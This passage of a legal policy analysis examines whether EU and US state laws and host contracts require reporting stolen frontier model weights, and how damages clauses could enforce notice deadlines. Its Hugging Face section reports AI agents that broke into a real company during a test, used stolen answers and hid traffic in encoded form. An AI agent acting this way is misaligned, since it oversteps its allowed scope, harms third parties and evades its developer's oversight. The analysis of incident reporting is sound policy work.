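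DORA makes providers return a bank's data because the bank could otherwise lose access to its records. A developer probably has another copy of its weights, so getting them back matters less to it than proof that the host has deleted every remaining copy, including backups. DORA's lack of deadlines would also hurt a developer more than a bank, since a bank can reverse some fraudulent payments days later. A law for weights would therefore have to set its own limits, in hours, for containment and for notice to the developer.

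The cost of inspections and live tests is a fair objection. A large cloud company can spread it over thousands of financial customers, but a host of frontier weights has few developers to share it. Smaller hosts might leave the business, leaving developers dependent on a few large ones. DORA reduces the burden by letting several firms share one test and by allowing other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Lawmakers could also limit the rules to weights above a certain value or capability, so that a host storing a shop's adapted chatbot would be exempt.

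Overlapping reports are already a problem. The Omnibus would let companies file reports under several laws through one entry point. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects this to have limited effect because some laws will remain outside it. He also says that once a company has filed a report, regulators in different countries may each take action over the same facts. The Council has since proposed a separate entry point for each country, which won't help much if a host operates in several.

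This is a good argument against adding a ninth official report to the Monday timetable, but a weak one against requiring the host to tell the developer. None of the three laws clearly requires that. The host could simply send the developer its early warning with other customers' details removed.

Financial supervisors probably also lack some of the expertise needed to assess a theft of weights. DORA requires their inspection teams to have expertise in technology and operational risk, and the outside experts who advise them come from fields such as financial stability and computer security. They could check most of what matters after a theft, including who requested the decryption key and how much data left the data center. But they would need AI specialists to judge how much harm someone could do with a half-trained model.

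Supervision would also create a security risk. DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and show it to the supervisor on request. An intruder who obtained a similar register for weights would learn which companies hold the most valuable models. DORA's drafters asked the authorities to study a single EU hub for incident reports and to weigh the danger of concentrating so much sensitive information in one place. The same danger is a reason to begin with mandatory contract terms, which need no central register, and to add a supervisor only if hosts ignore those terms.

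## Frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

None of the European rules for cloud hosts mentions model weights, but four newer laws on advanced AI cover stolen models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU AI Act. All four require the developer to report, so a host that only stores the weights has no duty to report under them. The three American laws also exclude most thefts, because the copying of a model's weights must be reported only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

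### The same definition in three states

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". This includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that indicates a higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident in which a frontier model does something such as carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

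New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition. The enacted text requires actual harm for every kind of incident except deception, and the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. Press summaries can make the laws sound broader. Capitol News Illinois (2026), for example, wrote that developers must report any incident that could cause harm, and put the property damage threshold at $1 million.

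Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January and uses them in November to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under all three laws, the theft becomes reportable only in November. Even then, the developer has to find out that the attacker used its model, which is hard when the thief runs it on private machines. A report ten months after the theft may help investigators, but it comes too late to help contain the breach.

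All three laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadline doesn't apply when a thief seems about to use a stolen model in an attack, because the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone.

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 uses a wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". But that definition only helps to determine which employees the law protects, and doesn't widen what a developer must report.

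### What New York removed from its original Act

The first version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have covered many more thefts. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to a model's weights among the events that a developer would have had to report, even before anyone was hurt, if they suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The theft of a weak model might still have fallen outside the law, but the theft of one that its developer had withheld as too dangerous would surely have qualified.

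Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The compromise kept New York's shorter reporting deadline but adopted California's definition.

| | Original Act | As amended |
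|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable if it suggested a risk of critical harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Unauthorised use of the model | Reportable on the same condition | Not listed |
| Time limit | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
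| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Alston & Bird describe the original recipients, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change in penalties. The RAISE Act's original wording listed "unauthorized use", so it might also have covered the group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026. The amended definition doesn't cover that group, because they used the model without accessing its weights.

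New York's amended RAISE Act is slightly unclear about when its 72-hour reporting period starts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Hochul said that the period would start when a critical safety incident was determined to have occurred. That would have let a developer delay its report by delaying its determination. The enacted text adds a second starting point, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, but it joins the two with "or", so a developer might claim that it can choose the later one. A court would probably reject this claim. A developer seldom determines that an incident has occurred before it has reason to believe so, which means the later starting point would usually be the determination, and the second one would have no purpose.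 Illinois avoided the problem by using only reasonable belief as the starting point.

### Europe's five-day limit for stolen weights

The EU AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires a company that provides such a model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The company must also adequately protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks.

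The EU AI Act doesn't clearly require a model theft to be reported if it causes no harm. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, in the preamble, mentions "unauthorised access or model theft", but as something a provider's security should guard against.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by setting out how a provider can show that it complies with Article 55. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights. The limit for reporting a death is ten days. The shorter limit for a breach makes some sense, because a thief may be about to use the model.

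The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for other serious incidents. The first report may be incomplete if the provider says what is missing. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

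A theft of weights, unlike the theft of an access key, may never be fully resolved. If "resolved" means the intruder has left, the final report could be due within a few months. If it means the stolen copy can no longer do harm, the provider could be sending 13 updates a year indefinitely. The first reading is more practical, but the AI Office should still want to know if the stolen model turns up later.

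Providers don't have to follow the Code and can show compliance in other ways, so a provider that hasn't signed could argue that a theft with no known victims is not a serious incident. Samwald and colleagues note that even following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall would remove only the copies that the provider and its customers control. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

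| Part of the duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party bound | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Theft of weights that causes death or injury | The same | The same | Serious incident; the Code includes theft of weights |
| Clock start | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Awareness, under the Code |
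| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 5 days under the Code |
| Required act | Report | Report | Report | Report, update and propose corrective measures |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| Proof | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description | The same | The same | Timeline, harm, chain of events and root cause, under the Code |
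| Remedy | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The state penalties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but cannot be fined under these provisions if they fail to do so.

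### Why a host has no duty to report

The state laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Renting out the chips for that training or storing the trained model doesn't make a company a developer. The European duties similarly fall on the provider that puts the model on the market.

Some hosts also build their own models. Google, for instance, could be a frontier developer under the state laws and also store Anthropic's weights. But a developer has to report only incidents that concern "its" frontier models. If an intruder copied a Claude model from Google's machines and somebody died as a result, Anthropic would have the duty to report it.

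Among the state laws' provisions, the registration rules in Illinois and New York come closest to binding a host. Under Illinois's SB 315, "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without the required disclosure statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and New York has a similar rule. A cloud company that runs a developer's model arguably "operates" it, but only a large frontier developer has to file the statement, so the host probably has nothing to file. Even if it did, the statement covers ownership and contact details, not breaches.

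#### How the laws reach a host indirectly

The state laws give developers reasons to control their hosts. In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from being changed or transferred without permission by anyone inside or outside the company. It must follow the framework, and breaking it can bring the same fine as failing to report. For example, if a developer's framework requires every host to warn it of a breach within four hours, but the developer signs a contract without that term, the state could fine the developer before any breach occurs.

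This gives a developer an argument for demanding good terms from a cloud company, but it may also tempt the developer to publish only vague promises. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors' assessment of internal controls must cover how contractors carry out the framework, and those contractors could well include hosts. The law entitles auditors to the materials they need but does not explicitly require hosts to supply them, so the developer would have to secure that in its contract.

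Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for protecting a model's physical infrastructure, even if another company owns it. The Code of Practice also calls for background checks on contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. A developer can't check a cloud company's engineers without the company's agreement. Unlike DORA, Article 55 doesn't specify what a contract with a host must contain.

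### Reporting a breach that the host has kept quiet

Under all of these laws, the time limit for reporting a theft starts when the developer itself discovers it, believes it has happened or becomes aware of it. If the host is slow to tell the developer, that delay is added to the developer's own before the government receives a report. None of these laws punishes a developer for failing to report a theft it doesn't know about.

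Suppose a host discovers that an intruder has copied a model and takes nine days to tell the developer, as long as Fireworks took to tell Notion. Suppose also that the theft has already injured someone, so the state laws apply. If the developer then takes the full time allowed, it will notify New York and Illinois on day 12, the AI Office on day 14 under the Code, and California on day 24. Shortening California's limit to 72 hours would bring notice there forward by up to 12 days. Requiring the host to tell the developer within a day would bring notice forward by eight days in every jurisdiction.

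Nothing in the laws attributes a host's knowledge to the developer, and a host is usually an independent contractor. A regulator might still argue that the developer knows whatever its host knows, because the host acts on its behalf. Making the host an official recipient of breach reports would strengthen this argument, and the developer's legal deadline might then start running before anyone at the developer knew of the breach.

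The host can voluntarily report a breach itself. All three states must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, but officials only "may" review those reports, while they must review reports from developers. Under the Code of Practice, providers should offer clear channels for third parties to report incidents to them. A host could use such a channel, but the Code does not require it to.

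Employees could be another source, but the whistleblower rules in California and Illinois bind frontier developers, not hosts. A host's security engineer who reported a hidden theft would have to rely on more general laws for protection. Evidence may also be lost if a host stays silent. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of it. They ask providers to keep track of relevant information beforehand, but a provider can't keep a host's logs unless the host sends them.

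New York's law lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm from an incident. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says this lets developers distinguish between what they controlled and what third parties controlled. The provision might help a developer whose host left a security gap, but it doesn't give the developer a claim against the host. None of the three state laws allows private lawsuits over missed reports.

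### Weights copied from a host with no known harm

If an intruder copies a frontier developer's weights and nobody is known to have been hurt, none of the three state laws requires the developer or the host to report the theft. A provider following the European Code has five days to report it. The host may also have to warn a European government under NIS2.

All three states prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. A developer that knew thieves had its most dangerous model but kept publicly claiming that its weights were secure might break this rule, even though it had no duty to report the theft.

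State law has stricter reporting rules for much less valuable files. Cybernews reports that Illinois received a filing about the Uber data stolen through Fireworks because some of the stolen driver's licence details belonged to its residents. Nobody had to show that a driver had been harmed. Once SB 315 takes effect, companies would still have to report stolen licence details to Illinois, but not necessarily the theft of a frontier model.

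### The Fireworks breaches

The October breaches at Fireworks would not trigger the state laws on the facts known so far. No report links a death or injury to the stolen models, which were probably public models that customers had adapted.

A business that slightly adapted a very large public model might seem to have trained a frontier model, because the state laws count the computing used for both the original training and any later training towards the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. However, California and New York define the developer as the person who has used or intends to use that much computing, which would normally exclude the business. Illinois' wording is less clear, but its legislature is very unlikely to have meant to regulate every company with a customised chatbot.

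Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in October. New York's and Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027. The European rules were enforceable by October, but they apply to providers of models with systemic risk, and it's doubtful that adapting a model made any of Fireworks' affected customers such a provider. Whether the customers had a right to be told about stolen weights therefore depended on their contracts.

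### The Hugging Face breach

The main question in July was whether OpenAI had to report that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. None of these laws required Hugging Face, the victim, to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that OpenAI may not have had a duty to report either.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that the breach didn't cause. That leaves deception, which has three elements, and all of them must be present:

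- The model has to use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The agents tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts in July didn't establish whether they had hidden it.
- The deception has to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. This was probably true, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
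- The incident has to demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial loss.

Their last point is open to challenge. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The legal test is whether the incident demonstrated a higher *risk*, so the small loss in this case doesn't settle the matter. But a lawyer for the developer could reply that breaking into a file-sharing platform is far less serious than killing 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

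Details that emerged later don't establish whether the first element was met. The law requires deception of the developer. The agents' encoded traffic and encrypted archive look like concealment, but they may have been intended to evade Hugging Face's defences.

California officials might not have learned much from a report. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day, two weeks before a 15-day limit would have expired. California asks only for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If the breach counted as a serious cyberattack involving its model, a developer following the European Code would have had to report it by 25 July and explain the cause in more detail. The Commission could not yet have enforced either requirement.

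### Arnold and Llerena's proposals

Arnold and Llerena object that the laws require a developer to report only after it has established difficult facts, such as whether a model deceived anyone, when investigators often need the report to establish them. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, along with other events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. They would also let regulators adjust these categories as they learn more.

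They would also give officials power to investigate, because a date and a short summary leave out most of what matters. Their questions include how long the developer took to notice a breach, stop it and alert the people affected. Those questions would be just as useful to ask a host.

To keep the burden reasonable, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments without minimum standards for those assessments, because a developer could then avoid reporting by assessing less.

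Making theft reportable even if it has caused no harm would fix the worst flaw in the state definitions, but the host would still have no duty to disclose it. Legislators would also need to require anyone who stores a frontier developer's weights to tell the developer about a suspected theft. The developer could then make the official report.

### The case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, prefers to keep mandatory reporting narrow. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) separates formal reports to governments from the ongoing exchange of warnings between companies. This exchange depends on trust, and companies will share less if a warning can lead to a fine.

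This could happen under New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. If one developer privately warns another that an intruder has been seen at their common host, the warning might contain enough facts to start the second developer's 72 hours. That developer might then prefer not to receive such warnings. A rule against using a shared warning to penalise its sender would reduce the problem, but the recipient would still have a duty to report.

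The Forum's members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. It covers flaws in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples or figures, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

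Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members, so the agreement connects several of the largest hosts with developers whose weights they hold. However, the Forum describes them as organisations at the frontier of AI development, and the agreement doesn't commit hosts to notifying each customer. Fireworks and Hugging Face aren't among the six companies in the pilot.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that broad definitions would give officials too many reports of minor events, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. This is a good reason not to require a report of every failed login, but a much weaker reason to exempt thefts of weights, which are rare in the public record and easy to define. The dispute partly depends on whether a theft is only a warning of possible harm until someone misuses the model. The developer's loss is complete once the weights are stolen, so reporting the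 theft should be mandatory even if no misuse has followed.

#### Unreliable and sensitive reports

The Forum is also concerned that short deadlines can produce "premature and unreliable reports" if they assume that a company already knows the cause. Fireworks' early statements, which it later had to correct, support this.

The state laws require very little in a first report and allow the developer to amend it, and the European Code allows a provider to leave gaps. None of them requires a full investigation within the time limit, so the Forum's objection applies mainly to officials who treat a first report as final. A developer can reduce that risk by reporting what the host has confirmed and marking the rest as unknown.

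Reports can also reveal sensitive details. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government, while New York's officials "may consider" those risks.

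This danger is greater for the European reports, which include the chain of events and the root cause. A thief who obtained one before the host fixed the flaw could use it to break in again. The state forms don't require developers to explain how the intruder got in, so a developer could leave that out until the host has closed the entry point.

Too much secrecy would also be a problem. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, since the same flaw may exist elsewhere. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of a report, but not the other developers whose weights are on the same host.

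## Writing time limits that can be enforced

None of the laws on cloud hosting or advanced AI clearly entitles a developer to hear from its host that someone has stolen its weights, so the developer has to secure that right by contract. A deadline achieves little unless the host faces consequences for missing it. The developer can claim damages, collect a sum that the parties fixed in advance, end the contract, audit the host or claim on insurance. It can also ask a court for orders against whoever has the weights. Most of these remedies depend on proof, which is hard to find when the original file is still in place.

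### Damages

A court awarding damages for breach of contract tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, but a common clause can defeat most of the claim. In November 2010, hackers broke into Silverpop, which sent marketing emails for 1,500 customers. One customer, Leading Market Technologies (LMT), had stored a list of 495,591 email addresses there. LMT sued for the value of the list, arguing that no reasonable business would buy it after a hacker had seen it.

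In *Silverpop Systems, Inc. v. Leading Market Technologies, Inc* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit rejected Leading Market Technologies' (LMT's) claims over a breach of its email list, which Silverpop stored. The contract excluded consequential damages, which the court took to mean losses beyond the value of the promised service. LMT had paid for email marketing, and safe storage of the list "was not the purpose of the agreement", so the court treated the list's lost value as consequential. According to Data Protection Report's *Recent case highlights the dangers of consequential damage waivers in IT contracts* (2016), the exclusion barred all damages from the breach. LMT's negligence claim also failed, partly because LMT offered no evidence of the security standard that Silverpop should have met.

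A developer pays its host for computing, so the host could make the same argument about weights. The contract should therefore state that keeping the weights secret is one of its main purposes, count their lost value as a direct loss, and name a security standard. The Silverpop decision applied Georgia law, and the appeals court marked it as not for publication, which limits its authority, but another host's lawyers could still use its reasoning.

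Damages for late notice are harder still to prove. Suppose a thief finishes copying the weights at 2 a.m., the contract requires notice by 4 a.m., and the host calls four days later. The host has broken the contract, but calling on time would not have saved the weights. The developer can claim only for the value of what it could have done in those four days, such as warning its other hosts, and it has to prove that value.

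A liability cap limits what even a successful claim can recover, though some courts make an exception for very bad conduct. Over a weekend in March 2004, burglars spent several hours cutting into a Manhattan bank's vault, and nobody called the police. The bank's contracts with two alarm companies limited their liability to $250. In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals held that such limits don't protect a company from a claim of gross negligence, which means reckless indifference to other people's rights. The bank had alleged that both companies knew for weeks or months that the equipment was failing and told nobody at the branch.

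In an earlier New York appeal, reproduced by law.co, the court instead enforced the limit. An alarm company's employee had twice failed to respond to a signal despite hourly reminders, which the court called ordinary negligence. On that reasoning, a host whose staff overlooked alerts for a weekend would probably keep its cap, while a host that knew about an intruder for weeks and said nothing might lose it.

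### A $200 million cap on $1 billion weights

Suppose a developer pays its host $200 million a year, the contract caps the host's liability at one year's fees, and the weights cost $1 billion to produce. (These figures are invented.) However strong its claim, the developer can recover at most 20 per cent of what the weights cost.

A charge of $500,000 for each hour that notice is late would reach the cap after 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. If the host had 24 hours to give notice and took nine days, as Fireworks did with Notion, it would be 192 hours late and owe $96 million. If the charge counts towards the cap, that would leave $104 million for all other losses.

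Counting the charge towards the cap also gives the host a reason not to report a theft. Suppose the host's security was so poor that it would owe the full $200 million if it admitted the theft. It would owe no more if it said nothing and the developer found out a month later, and the developer might never find out.

The charge should therefore have its own limit, on top of the cap. The limit needed depends on how likely a silent host is to be caught. If the chance is 50 per cent, the limit must be at least $200 million, because half of the $400 million total equals the $200 million the host would have paid by reporting the breach. If the chance is 80 per cent, $50 million is enough, since 80 per cent of $250 million is also $200 million. Better evidence can thus replace a large part of the charge, and a host is more likely to agree to it than to a higher charge. The calculation leaves out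 damage to the host's reputation, which would further discourage silence.

### When a fixed sum is a penalty

Courts in England and the United States refuse to enforce a fixed sum that amounts to a penalty. The leading English case, the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), distinguishes a primary obligation, such as giving notice within an hour, from a secondary obligation, such as paying for each hour of delay. The secondary obligation is a penalty if the burden on the party that broke the contract is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance of the primary obligation.

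According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lord Mance, one of the judges, divided this into two steps. A court first identifies the legitimate business interest that the clause protects, then considers whether the sum is extravagant in relation to that interest. The interest can go beyond compensation. A developer wants prompt notice so that it can withhold its decryption key, warn other hosts and meet its own reporting deadlines, and it has these interests even if nobody can value them in money.

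An old shipbuilding case is the closest precedent for an hourly charge. In 1904 the House of Lords upheld a charge of £500 for each week that a shipbuilder delivered late. Eleven years later, in a case about tyres, Lord Dunedin set out four tests that the UK Supreme Court still considers adequate for simple clauses. Three of them matter here:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant compared with the greatest loss that could follow from the breach. In the invented contract, 400 hours of charges come to $200 million, and the weights cost five times as much.
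- A court presumes that a sum is a penalty if the same amount is due for breaches of very different gravity. A clause charging $500,000 an hour for any late notice would be vulnerable, because it would treat a key to an empty test machine like a stolen model.
- A sum doesn't become a penalty merely because nobody could have estimated the loss precisely.

When two well-advised companies of similar bargaining power negotiate a sum, English courts also start from a strong presumption that the companies are "the best judges of what is legitimate". A frontier developer and a large cloud company would probably qualify.

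Under the American test, the sum must be "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. The test is in section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of the law written by judges, professors and lawyers. It is not a statute, but many state courts have adopted it, according to the International Franchise Association (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions* cites a similar Supreme Court test from 1947, under which the sum must be a fair attempt to fix compensation for the expected loss.

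This wording ties the sum more closely to loss than the English test does, so a developer contracting under American law should record how it calculated the sum. If it expects each hour of delay to add 0.05 percentage points to the chance that a thief succeeds in stealing weights worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $500,000 an hour. This estimate is a guess, but the difficulty of proving the loss counts in the developer's favour.

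The hourly charge for weights should fall over time, because the estimate is much weaker for the 300th hour than for the third. By the 300th hour, a thief has either finished or gone. In contrast, a State of New Jersey document (2019) sets charges for downtime on an automated telephone system that rise from $1,000 for an outage of up to an hour to $6,000 an hour after the second. For weights, the developer might ask for $1 million an hour for the first 48 hours and $250,000 an hour after that. The total would reach $200 million in 656 hours, and a late host would still have a reason to call.

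If the intruder had copied nothing, the host would also argue that its late call caused no loss. This shouldn't matter in England, because courts there judge the clause as of the day the parties agreed to it. In the United States, the words "anticipated *or* actual" suggest that a reasonable forecast is enough, but a judge may be reluctant to award $50 million for a delay that plainly did no harm. The parties could set a lower rate for cases where the host's records show that the weights never left.

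Asking for too much is risky because an English court that finds a clause to be a penalty throws out the whole clause instead of reducing the sum to a sensible amount. The developer can then claim only ordinary damages, which for late notice may be close to nothing.

#### A fixed sum for each person affected

American law already requires some contractors to pay fixed sums for data breaches. A contractor that handles veterans' sensitive personal information must accept the Department of Veterans Affairs clause *Liquidated Damages—Reimbursement for Data Breach Costs* (2023). The clause requires the contractor to report any security incident immediately and to pay a set amount per affected person if its failure causes a breach. The money covers notices, credit monitoring, identity theft insurance and similar costs.

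A draft of the New Hampshire DHHS's *Medicaid Care Management Services Contract* instead charges a flat $100,000 for each security failure that results in a breach of health data, whether the breach exposes one patient or a million. A charge per person would reflect the loss better, and it is easy to calculate for personal data. At a hypothetical $30 per person, the charge for the first Fireworks breach, after which Uber notified 149,346 people, would have been about $4.5 million.

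Payment under the veterans' clause replaces actual damages, so the government normally can't collect both. A developer should specify that an hourly charge replaces only the damages for delay. Otherwise the host may argue that the charge also settles the claim for the stolen weights.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Contract damages cover the loss of the party that sues. The Manhattan burglars took $589,750 of the bank's cash and $926,512 of property from its customers' safe deposit boxes. The New York Court of Appeals let the bank pursue its own losses against one alarm company, but not its customers' losses, because the bank had not shown a right to claim them.

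The same gap could be much larger for weights. If a thief used a stolen model to shut down hospitals and caused $3 billion of harm, the patients and hospitals would bear that loss. The developer could recover only what it had to pay them, if anything, up to the cap. *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the Hugging Face breach, quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who calls a laboratory's test that imposes costs on third parties "a classic externality". A developer and its host could agree on a long deadline that is cheap to meet and suits them both, and the hospitals would have no say in it.

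The developer also cannot simply add the public's losses to its hourly charge. Both penalty tests are based on the developer's own loss or interest, so harm to others counts only to the extent that it affects the developer, for example through lawsuits or a fine.

Victims may be able to sue the host directly for negligence. The New York judges cited an earlier case in which a fire alarm company could face such a claim because its carelessness affected "a significant public interest", though they found no such duty in the bank's case. The theft of a dangerous model is arguably closer to a fire than to a burglary, because it can endanger the public. But a victim would first have to trace the attack to the stolen copy.

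### Termination, audits and insurance

Ending the contract can protect only the next model, since the current one has already been stolen. The threat to end it is also weak if changing hosts is expensive for the developer. Under the veterans' clause, a contractor that loses its contract for default can owe the fixed sum plus the extra cost of buying the service elsewhere. A developer should ask for the same. If a replacement for the invented contract cost 15 per cent more, the old host would owe $30 million for each remaining year.

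The other remedies depend on the right to audit. The developer can't collect an hourly charge unless it can show when the first alert went off, and only the host's records show that. The developer should therefore be able to inspect those records, including the original alerts and their times, whenever it has reason to suspect a breach, not just once a year.

Insurance matters most when the host is small. An inference company with $20 million in the bank cannot pay a $200 million claim, even if its contract makes it liable, so the developer should require it to hold enough insurance. Policies may not fully cover AI incidents. Zick advises companies to check whether theirs exclude losses caused by AI systems rather than human attackers, and whether they cover harm to other organisations.

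Contract terms about the developer's own insurance also need care. One of the alarm companies in the Manhattan case avoided all liability because the bank had agreed to recover any loss only from its insurer. The court enforced that term even though the bank had adequately alleged gross negligence. A developer that signs such a term gives up its claim against the host, even if the host is grossly negligent.

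Insurers could also give hosts a reason to report on time. The Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* suggests that insurers make reporting an incident a condition of cover. A host that hid a breach would then risk having to pay the whole claim itself.

### Court orders under trade-secret law

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who takes it by improper means, or who acquires it knowing that someone else did. The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar laws. A court can award damages and order the defendant to stop using the secret. In extraordinary cases, an American court can have the material seized before the defendant knows about the lawsuit, which helps when someone could otherwise copy the file again in an afternoon.

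The owner has to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Strict terms for hosts help show this. If a developer left its weights with a host that had no duty to protect them or report a breach, the thief could argue that the developer had not taken reasonable measures.

Such orders work against a company that has offices, customers and something to lose. If a competitor bought stolen weights, a court could make it stop selling the model. The orders are nearly useless against a foreign intelligence agency or an anonymous leaker. Once the weights are freely available, as LLaMA's were within days, they may no longer count as a secret.

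A developer might also want a court to order its host to preserve logs or hand them over. Courts usually refuse to order performance of a contract if money would be an adequate substitute. The UK Supreme Court gives land and ships as typical exceptions, because each is unique. The logs of a particular break-in are also unique, and money can't replace them. But even an urgent application takes time to prepare, so a court order would come too late to stop a transfer that will finish in two hours.

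### Terms for keys, personal data and weights

The table below is an illustration. Its time limits are starting points for negotiation, and all of them run from the first alert.

| Term | Access keys | Personal data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected access to any system that stores keys, because copying a key leaves almost no trace | Suspected access to any system that holds the data, because people can be at risk before anyone proves copying | Suspected access, or any transfer to an unapproved machine, because proof of copying may never appear |
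| Containment limit | 1 hour to revoke every key the host controls, because misuse can cost over $100,000 an hour | 4 hours, because large datasets take hours to copy | 15 minutes to slow outgoing traffic and 4 hours to remove the intruder, because slowing the copy buys time |
| First notice | 1 hour, because some keys can be revoked only by the customer | 24 hours, because the host needs time to find out whose data it was | 1 hour, by telephone, because the developer can still withhold its decryption key |
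| Later notices | Daily until every key is replaced, because one key can lead to others | Every 3 days, because the customer needs an accurate list of people to warn | Daily until containment, then a full report in 30 days, because the developer must decide whether to treat the weights as lost |
| Recovery acts | Issue new keys and remove accounts the intruder created, because revocation leaves those open | Correct altered records and pay for warnings, because nobody can recall the copies | Encrypt under a new key, check hashes and delete spare copies, because the host can still prevent a second theft |
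| Proof | A list of exposed keys and their recent use, because customers must look for misuse | Records of which files the intruder opened, because these limit the number of people to warn | Egress records, key requests and disk images, because a matching hash can't rule out copying |

#### What an encrypted host can still report

Some hosts will object that they can't promise any of this for weights they can't see. If the developer holds the encryption key or uses confidential computing, the host may not know which machines run the model and can't tell whether an intruder has read the weights.

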